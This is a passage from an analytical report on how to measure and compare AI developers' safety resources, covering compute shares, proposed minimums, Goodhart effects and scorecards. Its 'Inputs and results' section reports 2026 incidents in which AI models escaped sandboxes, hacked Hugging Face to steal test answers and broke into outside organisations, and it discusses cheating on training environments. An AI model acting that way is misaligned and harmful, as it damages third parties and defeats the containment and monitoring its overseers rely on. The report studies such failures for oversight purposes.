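The share is the better guide to priorities. It also matters more if danger grows with capability research, because Lab A does 9 units of other research for each unit of safety work and Lab B does 24.

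The amount of compute is a better guide than the share to what the safety teams can do. Lab B can run an experiment that needs 15 units, and Lab A can't. If the experiment produces a method that other developers can copy, they benefit too, however small a share of Lab B's compute the experiment used.

Which lab has more compute left for long-term safety research depends on how its immediate safety needs grow with its size. Suppose Lab A has 100 units of research compute and 10 units for safety, while Lab B has 500 and 20. If testing a new model takes 8 units at any lab, Lab A has 2 safety units left and Lab B has 12. But if the main need is monitoring the lab's own agents, and this takes 3% of research compute, Lab A has 7 left and Lab B has 5. With these budgets, Lab B has more left only if the needs that grow with size stay below 2.5% of research compute.

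Gan assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share, so a steady 5% adds the same amount of knowledge each month even after the lab's compute doubles. The model also has diminishing returns, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If amounts had similar diminishing returns, Lab B's 20 units would produce much less than twice as much safety as Lab A's 10.

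A single score hides the difference between the share of a lab's resources that goes to safety and the total amount. Suppose a scorecard gives the leading lab 100 points on each measure and the other lab points in proportion. Lab A gets 100 for share and 50 for amount, and Lab B gets 40 and 100. With equal weights, Lab A leads by 75 to 70. If amount counts for 60% of the score, Lab B leads by 76 to 70. An assessor should publish both the share and the amount and explain what each is useful for.

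### How much would be enough

In the best-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to funding for capabilities, although safety would get only half as much if the other two-thirds all went to capabilities.

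Bengio and colleagues don't derive the one-third figure, but they argue that safety gets far too little attention and cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about it. Their list of work is broad, including reducing bias and building defences against AI-enabled attacks, so a developer could count some projects towards the third that a narrower measure would exclude.

Newer proposals often use other denominators. AI Futures Project suggests that at least 25% of all compute go to safety and at least 70% to serving outside customers. Capability research would then get at most 5%, and safety would get at least 83% of research compute (25/30). ptd also proposes 25%, but without a clear denominator.

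The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers a policy triggered by risk to a fixed share of resources for safety. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, the policy would encourage developers to move resources from the risky activities to safety research or wider use of AI.

The next table converts the two fixed minimums for a developer that uses 66% of its compute for research, roughly the share Anthropic used in the first half of 2026. It treats compute as a stand-in for the whole research budget.

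| | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | 33% | 22% |
| AI Futures Project, starting level | 8% | 5% |
| AI Futures Project, later level | 38% | 25% |
| Anthropic's safety research, one week in July 2026 | 6% | 4% |

Anthropic would need more than five times as much safety compute to reach a third, but only about a quarter more to reach the AI Futures Project's starting level. However, that proposal counts only research the company publishes and compute it donates to safety nonprofits.

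No evidence supports any of these numbers over the others. Even a figure from a detailed model can depend mostly on the model's assumptions. In Gan's main scenario, compute taken from customer service can give safety a constant share of at most 14.8% of all compute, because Gan limits customers' loss to 11.5% of the service they would otherwise receive during an 18-month period of rapid progress. The scenario starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project example. With the same limit and more of the safety work done early, the chance falls to 51%, which few people would consider low enough. Gan says these figures are not estimates.

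Despite this objection, a modest minimum may be reasonable even if nobody can show that its level is right. In the same model, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also advances capability. That exception matters because so much safety work is dual-purpose.

AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, and gives the example of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. But applying such a limit would depend on outside assessors' subjective estimates. A more practical approach is to look for necessary safety work that the developer left undone, such as alerts nobody reviewed or tests it skipped before a release. A developer that devotes 6% of its resources to safety and has no backlog of this work is more reassuring than one that devotes 15% and has a long backlog.

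### Inputs and results

People outside an AI company mostly care whether its systems cause harm, not how many chips its safety team uses. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that the two can be only weakly related.

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, with their safeguards removed. The models broke out of their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Anthropic then checked for similar cases and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside partner's test environment, so the Claude models didn't have to escape.

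| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published resource figure | Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it covers (August) | Safety takes about 6% of research compute (13–20 July) |
| Harm | Models hacked Hugging Face and other companies | Models broke into three organisations |
| Time until the developer noticed | Several days | Up to about three months |
| Work it paused | Reinforcement learning on its newest models, for two weeks | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks |

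Nobody could have predicted the bottom three rows from the first. But we can't use the results to rank the two companies' safety efforts. Anthropic found its incidents because it looked for them, and a developer with nobody to look would have reported none. Both companies also expanded their monitoring afterwards, so a comparison across the industry might find that developers with more monitoring have more incidents. Delays are also ambiguous, because a developer that postpones a release may be unusually careful or may have found a fault that it should have caught months earlier.

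A larger safety budget might not have prevented Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that its containment and monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Part of the problem was how Anthropic allocated its resources, which a company-wide total can't show.

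The best reply to this objection is that outsiders can examine inputs before any harm occurs. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, during which it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. If Anthropic had published the size of the backlog, outsiders would have had a warning months before the July disclosures, but it described the problem only at the end of August.

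Some evidence suggests that the backlog mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The company suspects that flawed environments contributed to its incidents but doesn't think they were the only cause. It also found a problem that counting reviewers wouldn't have revealed. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer.

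Results are an especially poor guide to the rarest and worst harms. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. For a developer with a 5% annual chance, the figure is still 77%. Five years without a catastrophe therefore do little to distinguish the two developers, although one is five times as likely to cause one in any given year.

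Low safety resources should count as a warning, but high ones are only weak reassurance. An assessor should compare a developer's safety resources with the work they have to cover, such as the number of agents to monitor or environments to vet.

### When a figure becomes a target

A safety share will probably become less informative once a regulator or a scorecard rewards it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. For example, a developer that uses 60 of its 1,000 units of research compute for safety, by the narrow measure, would be 40 units short if a new rule required 10%.

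| What the developer does | Reported share | What an assessor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 40 units from capability research to new safety projects | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | The broad measure rises, and so does staff time on safety |
| Relabels 40 units of dual-purpose work as pure safety | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | The broad measure stays the same |
| Uses 40 units from capability research to repeat old safety experiments | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | Compute per researcher rises, but there are no new projects |
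| Moves 400 units of capability research to a partner | 60 / 600 = 10% | Research compute falls, but spending doesn't |

Only the first response achieves the rule's purpose, although the third at least takes some chips away from capability research. The other indicators make the tricks easier to notice, so an assessor should keep collecting them even if the law depends on just one.

As an alternative to making developers publish the research, AI Futures Project suggests having auditors check that the compute went to safety work and estimate how much the company's own models would gain from it. The required share would then depend on the size of those gains. This would make relabelling less attractive, but the auditors would have to make difficult judgements about the value of research.

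Counting publications has similar problems, since a lab can split one study into three papers. A count also misses work that stays inside the company. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, current and former lab employees say that some safety research is held under long embargoes or never published, partly because of public relations concerns. The evidence is limited and anecdotal.

### What existing scorecards measure

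Company scorecards have mostly avoided these distortions by not measuring resources. The Future of Life Institute's latest index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, none of which measures a company's own safety compute, spending or staff. The institute chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. It says, for example, that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

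The nearest substitute is a count of technical safety publications since 2023. Anthropic has 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba Cloud 4, while the other four companies have none. Another indicator covers support for outside researchers, such as a Google DeepMind fund of $5 million to $15 million a year. The index therefore contains more detail about fairly small grants than about internal programmes, even though Anthropic's safety compute alone may have cost around $356 million in half a year.

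Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages the reviewers' grades. Anthropic came first with a score of 2.66, and OpenAI came second with 2.28. The index lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

The evidence in the index predates the July disclosures, but some of it is relevant to them. OpenAI had told the institute that outside safety tests of its model finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, and the index concluded that this left the risks of internal use largely unassessed. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause development. This criticism belongs under delivery on pledges in the panel.

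Other scorecards have different purposes. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch compiled much of the list of publications that the Future of Life Institute uses. The transparency indexes cover resources, but only for one model at a time. A future scorecard that adds company-wide resource figures should show them beside the grades and not average them in.

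### A template for stating a finding

A finding should give a range, from the narrow measure to the broad one, and separately state the assessor's confidence in it. Confidence is high if people outside the company have both checked the recorded work and searched for unrecorded resources, moderate if they have done only one of these, and low if they have done neither.

| Part of the finding | What to write | Example |
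|---|---|---|
| Question | What the reader wants to know | How much of its research compute did Lab B use for safety? |
| Boundary and period | Entities included, and dates | Lab B and all its subsidiaries, January to December 2027 |
| Range | Narrow to broad, as a share and an amount | 4% to 9%, or 20 to 45 units |
| Confidence | Level and reason | Moderate: an auditor found no errors in 30 safety projects, but nobody looked for unrecorded compute |
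| Other indicators | Staff, turnover, spending, compute per researcher, relative growth, pledges | 50 full-time equivalents; 12 people left; spending unknown; 0.4 units per researcher; relative growth of 0.8; no pledges |
| Workload and results | Unfinished work, incidents and delays | Two of five models released before all tests were complete; no known incidents |
| What would raise the range | Specific evidence | Records of safety projects in product teams that the log left out |
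| What would lower it | Specific evidence | 125 units of unrecorded capability research, which would cut the narrow share to 3.2% |
| Judgement | One or two sentences | Lab B's safety work is growing more slowly than its capability work, and it doesn't always finish testing before release. |
| Next review | A date, and events that would bring it forward | April 2028, or sooner after a serious incident or the loss of ten safety staff |
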